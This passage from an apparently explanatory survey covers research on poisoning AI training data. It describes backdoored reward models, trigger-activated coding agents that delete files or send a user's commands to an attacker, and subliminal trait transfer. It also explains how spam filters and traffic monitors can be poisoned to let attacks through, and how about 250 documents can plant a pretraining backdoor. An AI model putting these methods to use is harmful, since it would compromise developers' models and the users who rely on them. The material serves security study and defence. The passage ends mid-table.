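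The team added 3,500 such pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (a poisoning rate of 1%) and 2,000 pairs to 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). On Anthropic's data, an unpoisoned reward model scored an answer with a favourable mention higher than the original good answer 30.5% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the poisoned model. For unfavourable mentions, the rate rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 71.8%.

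In most of the experiments, one round of reinforcement learning doubled how often the final model produced the mentions the attacker wanted, and further rounds generally raised it further. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the poisoned answers were too similar to the originals in wording and meaning for detection to work well. Training the reward model and the main model on separate data did weaken the attack.

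### Why the reward model is easier to corrupt

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model was almost as corrupt at a poisoning rate of 4% as at 5%, picking the safer answer 30% and 28% of the time, respectively, when the trigger was present. But the backdoor reached the chat model only at 5%, so the main obstacle must be in the step between the two models.

The reward model is trained directly on the attacker's choices and only has to learn which of two finished answers to score higher. The main model instead writes its own answers during training. The reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the main model happens to write one, and a model that has already learned to refuse seldom writes one. According to Rando and Tramèr, extra poisoned examples help the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its bad judgements and by putting the trigger in more of the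 training prompts.

In best-of-N, the method that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, the reward model's influence depends heavily on what the main model already tends to write. For each prompt, the main model writes 32 answers, the reward model picks the best, and the main model trains on the selected answers. Suppose that an assistant names a certain kettle in 2% of its answers. The chance that at least one of 32 answers names it is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. A reward model that always chose that answer would put the kettle into almost half of the next round's training examples. But if the assistant named the kettle only once in 100,000 answers, the same reward model would raise its share to about 0.03%.

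This also explains why separating the two models' data helped. The poisoned dataset had supplied examples for both ordinary fine-tuning and the reward model, so the main model had already learned to mention the brand before reinforcement learning began. Answer length is even easier to manipulate, since every model already writes some long answers. RankPoison's reward model scored the longer of two answers higher only 50% of the time, up from 42%, but the main model's answers became 36% longer.

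### Poisoned demonstrations for coding agents

Developers now also train models on demonstrations of agents at work. Each demonstration records a whole task, including the model's reasoning, the files it opened and the commands it ran. A poisoned demonstration can teach a model to take a harmful action on someone's computer. Two publications from November 2026 deal with this threat. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker's code run on a user's machine. *Kerkoporta*, by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), reports a detailed experiment and shares three authors with the post.

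The attacker in that experiment fine-tunes a free model and publishes it as an improved coding assistant. NIST would classify this as model poisoning, but the backdoor enters through the training data. The team began with about 2,400 programming tasks that a large Qwen model had solved correctly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In some of these records, they placed a trigger in material that the agent read during the task. They then rewrote the agent's next step so that it acknowledged the trigger in its reasoning and issued a harmful command. One command deleted the user's working files, another secretly sent the user's commands to the attacker, and a third gave the attacker remote access. In the last two cases, the agent then finished its task as usual.

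Each poisoned record had a clean counterpart without the trigger, to teach the model not to act when the trigger was absent. The team added 600 or 1,200 poisoned records and described these as rates of 25% and 50%, relative to the number of clean records excluding the counterparts. Poisoned records made up about 17% or 25% of all the fine-tuning data, including the counterparts.

The students were Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Syros and colleagues tested them on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. The attack success rate was between 33% and 63% with 600 poisoned records, depending on the model and the command, and between 84% and 95% with 1,200. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command. When the poison was 10% of the clean data or less, the attack never succeeded on the new projects,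 though it sometimes did on tasks like those in training.

The attack's success depended on the written reasoning. When the team removed the sentences that acknowledged the trigger and the command, success on new projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to 0% for the larger one. BadAgent, an older attack without this reasoning, failed in the same way when the team adapted it to these models.

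The attack also worked when the poisoned models were used with other coding agents. In one test, the smaller and larger models had success rates of 97% and 91% in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an agent called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The attacker could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. The attack then never succeeded in Pi, or in Claude Code without that tool.

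Fine-tuning on the poisoned records made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which might have discouraged people from using them. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks reversed much of the damage without removing the backdoor. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and rose to 35.6% after 12 steps of this training, while the attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model did not recover on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where its score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after 22 steps, partly because it ran out of time on more tasks.

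A firm that sold only the demonstrations would be in a weaker position than the publisher of a finished model. It could write the same reasoning and commands, but the buyer would decide how much other data to mix in and how to train on it. The buyer could also read the demonstrations, where the reasoning openly refers to the trigger, while someone who downloads a finished model could not. The seller might not need to control the reinforcement learning stage, though, because a buyer who ran it on clean tasks would probably improve the model and leave the backdoor in place.

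An attacker may also be able to disguise the model's reasoning. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which researchers trained a model in stages until it gave the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

The attacks described so far all leave something in the data for a careful reader to find, even if only a suspicious number of favourable mentions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which leaves no visible sign. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated prompts, fine-tune a "student" model on those answers, and ask the student about cats.

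The unrelated answers can be lists of numbers. Before training the student, researchers discard any answers with formatting faults or a possible link to the trait, as *Mechanist* (2026) explains. Some students still come to share the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student trained only on numbers that answered a question about its favourite animal with a pun on purring. In the original experiments, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in an open Qwen model.

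The original explanation assumes that the teacher and student started as copies of the same model. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*. The matrix *J* describes how the starting model's outputs on the training prompts change with small changes in its weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative.

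Imitating the teacher on any subject can only pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student may pick up the love of cats too. A student that started from a different model would have a different *J*, and the overlap could be positive or negative. This account fits Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which the trait did not pass between models that had started from different random weights.

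The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same base, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that they don't need the same starting weights, pretraining data, model size or architecture. It also cites an experiment in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered. A buyer can therefore reduce the risk by using data from an unrelated model, but can't rule it out.

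Other results suggest that the effect depends on details of the model and the training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect for preferences about animals, actors and politicians, but its strength varied, and one model, Ministral, did not show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

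### What a buyer can learn by inspecting the data

Suppose the kettle maker secretly controls a company that sells synthetic arithmetic exercises. The company takes the buyer's own base model, instructs it to love the kettle brand, and has it write the solutions. The buyer's staff could read every exercise, check every answer and search for the brand's name without finding anything wrong. The experiments already include a similar filter, and the trait still gets through. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise warns that data that seems harmless may pass any inspection of its meaning.

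*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier researchers have also passed backdoors from teacher to student in this way. A buyer could detect a preference for one brand of kettle by asking the finished model about kettles, but would have to guess the trigger to detect a backdoor.

Buying data written by humans doesn't fully protect against a dishonest supplier. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which scores existing preference data by how well each example agrees with a biased teacher and keeps the best matches. A supplier could deliver only genuine human judgements and still choose them so that the buyer's model acquires a trait.

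Statistical tests are more promising than reading the data. Researchers have found ways to pick out the affected part of a dataset, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that these methods require knowing which trait to look for. They are therefore of little use against an unknown attacker. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead examines the weights that changed during LoRA fine-tuning to see which words they make more likely. This requires neither the original data nor a guess about the trait, but the buyer would have to train a model on the data first.

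A buyer can also throw away the supplier's answers and keep only the questions, much as Olmo 3's developers did with their chat prompts. This would stop the arithmetic company's attack, although the buyer would then be buying much less.

In the standard set-up, the student learns only from the biased teacher's data, whereas a commercial developer would usually mix one supplier's exercises with data from many other sources. Mixing would probably dilute the effect, so these experiments do not measure how well the attack would work on a real product.

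### Whether the attackers have too much access

The same doubt applies to the other studies. An attack that works in a laboratory may depend on more data, or more freedom, than a real employee would have. The main experiments on language models required the following:

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | Effect on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and ratings | 5%, about 2,100 conversations | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
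| Wang and colleagues | Ratings anywhere in the dataset | 5%, up to 16,500 ratings | 73% of answers longer |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New comparisons in a public dataset | 1–4.6%, or 2,000–3,500 pairs | Wanted mentions doubled in most tests |
| Syros and colleagues | All fine-tuning data and the training method | 17–25%, or 600–1,200 records | Harmful command in 33–95% of tests on new projects |

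Rando and Tramèr themselves call a 5% share "likely impractical". That seems right for a lone worker on a large crowdsourcing platform. If 1,000 people shared the labelling equally, 50 would have to conspire. The objection is weaker for a labelling company that handles a whole contract, because it supplies far more than 5%. One of its managers, or an intruder with access to its files, might also control that much.

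The freedom to write prompts also depends on how the developer organises the work. If one person writes the prompts and another ranks the answers, an attacker needs both jobs or an accomplice. Rando and Tramèr mention this precaution and also assume that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts during reinforcement learning and does not check for hostile ratings. A developer could change any of these conditions. Checking ratings is difficult, though, because honest raters often disagree, and a dataset about harmful requests will contain harmful prompts even without an attacker.

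The attacker in RankPoison has less control over each example but can see far more of the dataset. To choose the best ratings to reverse, the attacker has to search the entire dataset and train a reward model on honest ratings for comparison. A data manager could do that, but an ordinary rater sees only a small batch. A cruder version of the attack, which reversed a random selection of the ratings where the shorter answer had won, is closer to what a group of dishonest raters could achieve. It made answers 16% longer, compared with 36% for the full attack, and almost doubled the share of harmful answers, which a developer might well notice.

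The objection about shares is much weaker for some narrower attacks, because they need so few examples. Rando and Tramèr describe an earlier attack on ordinary fine-tuning that took around 100 poisoned examples to make a model write negatively, or produce nonsense, about a chosen subject. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports on a backdoor that needs as few as 90 examples, few enough to hide in a contractor's dataset. One employee could write that many in a week. The article advises companies to test models with inputs of different lengths.

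It is unclear how far these small numbers apply to current products. The preference experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now also use rewards that software can check, as Olmo 3's did, and a dishonest rater can't influence those. The recent results for coding agents also suggest that small numbers may not be enough, since even 10% was too little for the attack to work on unfamiliar projects. But those models were small, and the test required a complete, correctly formed command, which is harder to teach than praise for a product.

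Anyone can train a model however they like and release it for free, but getting people to choose it over the alternatives is difficult. Twelve steps of extra training raised the smaller Qwen model's score on terminal tasks above the original's, which would have given people a reason to choose it.

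## Experiments on users who poison systems that learn from them

A self-learning system sorts an email or answers a question, users respond with more email or a rating, and the operator trains the next version on those responses. Anyone with an account, or sometimes just an internet connection, can therefore try to corrupt the system.

Users have less control over each example than a dishonest labeller does. A spammer can send an email but can't mark it as legitimate, and a chatbot's customer can rate an answer but can't write it. Since 2004, researchers have tested how much an attacker can achieve under these restrictions.

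### Spam that retrains the filter

Statistical spam filters learn which words are common in junk mail and which in their owner's legitimate mail. Spammers began padding their messages with innocent words, and filter makers disagreed about whether this could damage the filters. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that each maker's answer seemed to depend on the kind of filter it sold.

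Graham-Cumming, who worked on a filter called POPFile, presented two tests in 2004. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a hidden image that alerted him if the message arrived. He trained a second filter on the results, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter. Only the attacker's filter learned from the results, so the attack did not corrupt the user's filter. Blocking remote images is enough to stop the attack.

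In 2006, Graham-Cumming attacked a victim's spam filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. The filter estimated how strongly a word indicated spam from the share of spam messages that contained it, so a flood of spam without the usual spam words would lower that share for all of them. He sent messages with a genuine spam header and a body of eight random letters. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of spam caught fell from 99.8% to about 97%, and 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through. He judged the attack real but impractical.

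Attackers can do far more damage by making a spam filter block legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who put common English words into spam used for training. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, took this idea much further. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. It gives each word *w* a score of

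P(*w*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. For rare words, the filter pulls the score towards a preset value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a total between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between.

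Suppose a hotel trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "kettle" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The hotel correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter. Now 106 of 5,101 spam messages contain "kettle", and its score rises to about 0.68. The scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise in the same way.

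The attacker doesn't need to falsify labels, since the emails really are spam. Adding words to an attack email doesn't weaken the effect of those already in it, so the best email for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim contains every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection based on email from the energy company Enron. When 1% of the training messages were attack emails containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most people would turn off a filter that made so many mistakes, which would also let the spam through.

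That 1% is a share of the number of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who checked message length would probably notice the attack.

A more targeted version needs much less text. A kettle maker competing for the hotel's business could send spam full of its rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter would later block the rival's offer. Nelson and colleagues simulated this by adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target email, the filter misclassified 60% of the targets. The team could detect the dictionary emails by measuring how much each one worsened the filter's results on existing mail, but this check missed the targeted attack because the target email had not yet arrived.

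### Making an attack look like normal traffic

Network monitors look for departures from normal traffic, so they must keep learning what normal traffic is. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a monitor based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The monitor subtracts these patterns from the current traffic and raises an alarm if what remains is too large.

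The attacker wants to eventually flood a target with traffic along one route through the network without setting off the alarm. During the training period, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume along that route, which makes the route look like one of the network's normal patterns. When the flood comes, the monitor subtracts most of it as ordinary variation, and too little remains to raise an alarm.

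The team tested the idea on records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. Trained on clean data, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Attackers did better if they could see how much traffic was already entering the network and add more when it was busy.

An operator might still notice a sudden 10% rise. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) therefore tests a strategy called "boiling frog", which spreads the poisoning over several rounds of retraining. Each round makes the monitor accept slightly more added traffic as normal, so the larger amount added in the next round doesn't stand out. This takes moderately longer but needs much less extra traffic. The strategy resembles the moving-centre attack that Kloft and Laskov analysed,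 but it widens the range of variation that the monitor treats as normal instead of shifting the centre of that range.

### Firewall rules learned from live requests

Honest traffic makes both of these systems somewhat harder to poison, because a word's score depends partly on legitimate mail and a network's main patterns depend on all its traffic. Other systems learn a list of everything they have seen, and one bad example may be enough to add an entry.

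*WAPP* (2026), by researchers at the Egyptian security company Cyshield and a branch of Coventry University, examines this problem in web firewalls. An ordinary firewall blocks requests that resemble known attacks. The researchers' firewall also learns what people normally type into each field of a website and blocks everything else. If usernames contain only letters and digits, it will reject a username containing the quotation marks and brackets that attackers use to insert commands. But if the check for known attacks misses such a username during training, the firewall may learn to allow those characters.

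The team tested the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website, using 990 honest requests and ten attack requests to check the finished rule. With no poison, the rule blocked all ten attacks. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% (about two requests), it admitted 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% (about five requests), it admitted half, and at 1% it admitted all ten. It still accepted every legitimate username in the test, so the site's operator would have noticed nothing wrong.

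These are the smallest poison counts of any experiment in this section. More honest traffic wouldn't help much, because an honest username without a quotation mark doesn't remove it from the list. However, the results come from test websites, and the team assumed that the poisoned requests had already passed the ordinary firewall.

The researchers' main remedy was to permit a special character only if it appeared in at least 90% of the values users entered. Together with checks on where requests came from and how they were spread over time, this rule blocked every attack on the username field even at a poisoning rate of 10%, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In a separate test, lowering the threshold to 10% removed the false alarms and still blocked every attack, but it would let anyone who sent a tenth of the field's requests get a special character permitted.

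Results were worse for free-text fields. A rule learned from clean comments admitted 30% of the attacks, because legitimate comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks. With the 90% threshold, the firewall blocked every legitimate comment in the test.

### Rewarding words that the model would not choose

As a user, the kettle maker could upvote praise for its kettles only if the shopping assistant already produced some. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the attacker avoids this limit by asking the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, then upvoting the false one whenever it appears. In the main example, the false sentence describes an invented African animal called a wag, and the true one states that no such animal exists.

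The attacker controls the prompt and the rating, and uses the prompt to supply the words for the model's answer. Hillel and colleagues measured how often models repeated the false sentence they were given. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 47%. Zephyr, a model of similar size used for most of the experiments, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with other text.

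The random choice matters because of how models learn from ratings. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the loss that training tries to reduce is

1 − σ(*f*β[*r* − *z*]).

Here *f* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The term *r* is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before training. The term *z* measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have moved from the reference overall, and β sets the strength of the effect. Training can reduce the loss by raising *r* after an upvote, which makes the answer more likely, or by lowering *r* after a downvote, which makes it less likely.

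Suppose the model produces the false sentence with probability *p*. The attacker can upvote the sentence only when it appears, so the number of upvotes is proportional to *p*. Near the start of training, each upvote raises the model's score for the sentence by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, because a model that already produces the sentence almost every time has little left to learn. The total effect is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. At 1% or 99%, the effect would be about 25 times weaker. Downvoting the true sentence whenever it appears adds another effect of the same size.

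Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead, as when a chatbot shows two and asks which is better. Its loss is

−log σ(β[*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)]).

A prompt that makes both sentences likely gives the attacker a good chance of seeing one of each. Training reduces this chance by widening the gap between the two sentences' probabilities.

The model may still not repeat the falsehood when someone simply asks what a wag is. The ratings directly change its answers to a strange prompt about random choices, and the attacker has to hope that the change carries over. To encourage this, Hillel and colleagues tried a second version of the attack that put the plain question at the end of the prompt.

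### What the ratings changed

In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset and stood in for ordinary users' feedback. Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper bound on what a user could do by giving the attacker direct access to the training data. This attacker could pair the plain question with the false answer and mark it as good, as a dishonest data supplier might. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows are for attackers who could only prompt the model and rate its answers.

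| Attack, with 200 poisoned examples in 2,000 | False or unsafe option chosen in multiple choice | False or unsafe content in open answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |
| User, invented animal, random choice only | 51% | No lasting effect |
| User, invented animal, with the question added | 65% | No lasting effect |
| User, false financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
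| User, insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| User, invented animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. The attacks barely changed its scores on a short test of general knowledge.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they appear. The questions about the animal had two options, so a model that had merely become unsure would score about 50%, close to the 51% for the simpler attack. The format also resembles the attack, since both show the model the true and false sentences and have it pick one. The model may have learned to prefer the planted sentence when given that choice, without learning to treat it as a fact.

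The answers to open-ended questions support this reading. When asked about the animal or the news without a list of options, the model reverted to its original answers, even after training on up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% of them poisoned. The falsehood appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that more poison would close the gap, but a user could not plausibly supply even half the dataset.

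The attack on code aimed to make the model write programs that don't check whether they are connected to the genuine website, which would let someone intercept their traffic. The model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the ratings only had to change which one it favoured. With just 200 poisoned examples, it wrote unsafe code in 60% of open-ended tasks. The kettle maker's aim is closer to this than to inventing an animal, because a shopping assistant has already learned about several brands and the attack only has to change which one it favours.

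Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%. The attack probably works with more than one loss, but its strength clearly depends on which loss is used. The poisoned conversations were also simulated. A script combined prepared prompts, answers and ratings into a dataset, which did not pass through any company's filters before reaching the model.

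### Prompts without ratings

Some developers collect users' prompts for reinforcement learning, but not their ratings, and use a reward model to score the answers. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could poison this stage with prompts alone. The attacker's aim was to make the model write toxic text whenever a prompt mentioned a certain politician.

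The attack exploits mistakes in the reward model. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that led to toxic answers which a reward model scored highly. If such a prompt contains the politician's name, reinforcement learning rewards the model for being toxic when that name appears. One version of the attack selected prompts from existing text. The other put a toxic sentence into the prompt and used software to find a prefix that would make a model repeat it. As in *LLM Hypnosis*, attackers get the model to say the words they want by putting them in the prompt.

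The attacker had no access to the target model or its reward model, so the team developed the prompts on GPT-2, a much older model, with a different reward model. They then trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on prompts of which 1% were poisoned. To measure toxicity, they gave the trained model abusive comments from Wikipedia and used a classifier to score its replies from 0 to 1. With selected prompts, adding the politician's name raised the average score by about 27%, from 0.109 to 0.138. With optimised prompts, it more than tripled the score, from 0.078 to 0.254. An unpoisoned model scored below 0.08 with or without the name.

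More poison did not reliably make the attack stronger. For the optimised prompts, the rise was 227% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 36% at 5%, 37% at 10%, 79% at 20% and 56% at 50%. This pattern is hard to explain, and chance differences between training runs may account for much of the variation. Results on smaller models were also uneven. With the trigger present, the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, was less toxic after one version of the attack than after clean training.

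The experiment is better evidence that prompts alone can have an effect than of how large the effect would be. Current chatbots would be harder targets, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they refuse many such prompts and may have better reward models. Still, the experiment suggests that keeping users' prompts but discarding the answers, as Olmo 3's developers did with chat data, protects ordinary fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, where a bad prompt can influence the answers the model learns from.

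### Participants who send updates

Participants in federated learning have more power than users who supply ratings or prompts, because they send changes to the model's weights. If a server averages the changes to a keyboard model from *n* phones, an attacker who wants to shift the shared model by δ can send *n*δ, which the averaging reduces to δ and adds to the other phones' contributions. The server can limit the size of each change, which cuts the attacker's influence to about 1/*n*, but the attacker can respond by enrolling many fake phones. An attacker who instead types misleading text and lets the phone train normally has much less control over the result.

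### One account among millions

*LLM Hypnosis* says in its abstract that "a single unprivileged user" can change a model for everyone. One person could certainly produce 200 ratings in a day or two, but those ratings might not make up 10% of the training data. If a company trained on a million ratings at a time, 10% would be 100,000.

Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In their experiments with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect. When the team mixed those examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones are about other things and don't counteract them. Experiments on pretraining also suggest that the number matters more than the share.

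That evidence covers poisoning rates down to about 1%. Nobody has shown that the attack works at 0.01%, the rate if a hundred ratings in a million were poisoned. The 73% figure also comes from a multiple-choice test in which the unpoisoned model was already wrong a third of the time.

Even if only the number of poisoned ratings matters during training, the operator decides how many ratings to train on. A company with a million ratings might train on a random sample of 10,000. An attacker who had submitted 100 ratings would then have one in the sample, on average, and would need to submit 10,000 to have 100 in it. With random sampling, the attacker's share of all feedback matters again, and a larger user base makes the attack harder.

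Chen and colleagues make the attack look easier by assuming a smaller system. They considered training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and used InstructGPT's average of about 38 prompts per customer. From these figures, they estimate that 2 to 10 malicious users could supply 1% of the data. The estimate is reasonable for a new or specialised product, such as an assistant for a single shop, but not for a chatbot with many millions of users.

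Attackers can automate their work by having language models pose as users. In tests, these automated users injected high levels of toxicity into chatbots that learn from dialogue. Groups of real users have also corrupted deployed systems, including Microsoft's Tay, and spammers have tried to do the same to Gmail's filter. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that user ratings can noticeably change a major product even when nobody is attacking it.

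An attacker who targets a narrow topic has to match only the amount of honest feedback on that topic, as in Kearns and Li's analysis. If one rating in 10,000 were about kettles, a million ratings would include only 100 kettle ratings, and a kettle maker could match that number with a few accounts.

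## Experiments on poison gathered during collection

Someone who plants text on the web usually can't know how much other data a model will learn from. Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Since 2024, several teams have tested this assumption by mixing poisoned documents into datasets of known size and training models on them. Like the experiments on data suppliers, most of these experiments assume that a developer has already accepted the poison.

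### The same 250 documents in small and large datasets

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models.

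The backdoor made a model write nonsense after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose nonsense because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes measurable only after the model has learned to refuse. They measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably garbled.

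The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. Small and large models acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of three datasets, and how many documents an attacker would need in each to match their share of the smallest model's standard dataset.

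| Dataset | Total tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | about 123,000 |

The attack on the 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the attack on the smallest model. It would have needed thousands if its success depended on the poisoning rate. The Olmo 3 row is only a calculation, since nobody has tested 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of that size.

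Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real effect of dilution. The runs on half and double the data help rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points in its original training. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It learned this within four fully poisoned batches from each starting point, even though the latest version had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest.

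### Why clean text does little to dilute a backdoor

As in Kearns and Li's analysis, clean text without the trigger provides no evidence against the planted rule. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be for an attack to succeed at a poisoning rate π in the simple case of a single artificial neuron. As π falls, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) if training barely changes the features that the neuron responds to, but only in proportion to π^(−1/4) if the neuron can learn new features.

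The poisoning rate in Souly and colleagues' experiment was about 22 times lower in the largest standard dataset than in the smallest. For that drop, the first formula would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong, and the second only 2.2 times as strong. Dilution therefore still matters in this theory, but only weakly when the network learns features. The comparison is loose because a text trigger has no obvious "strength".

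*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies availability poisoning, in which corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions on clean text, and relates this damage to the poisoning rate. The relationship changes with the model and the stage of training. Adding clean data lowers the poisoning rate, so a developer who does this can expect some protection against general damage, but much less against a backdoor.

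In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples after this hundredfold increase. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

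Other training choices had larger effects. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). The backdoor in Llama almost disappeared when the model was trained on all the poison first and then on enough clean data. An attacker who plants web pages controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the training data.

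### Which behaviours survive later training

A backdoor in a pretrained model is little use to an attacker if fine-tuning removes it. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their backdoors by fine-tuning on German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples trained the models directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know what to train against.

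Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied ordinary fine-tuning and preference tuning for helpfulness and safety. Most of the poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The team assumed the attacker didn't know how the developer would format real conversations, so they used the formats of five other models.

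| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after safety training |
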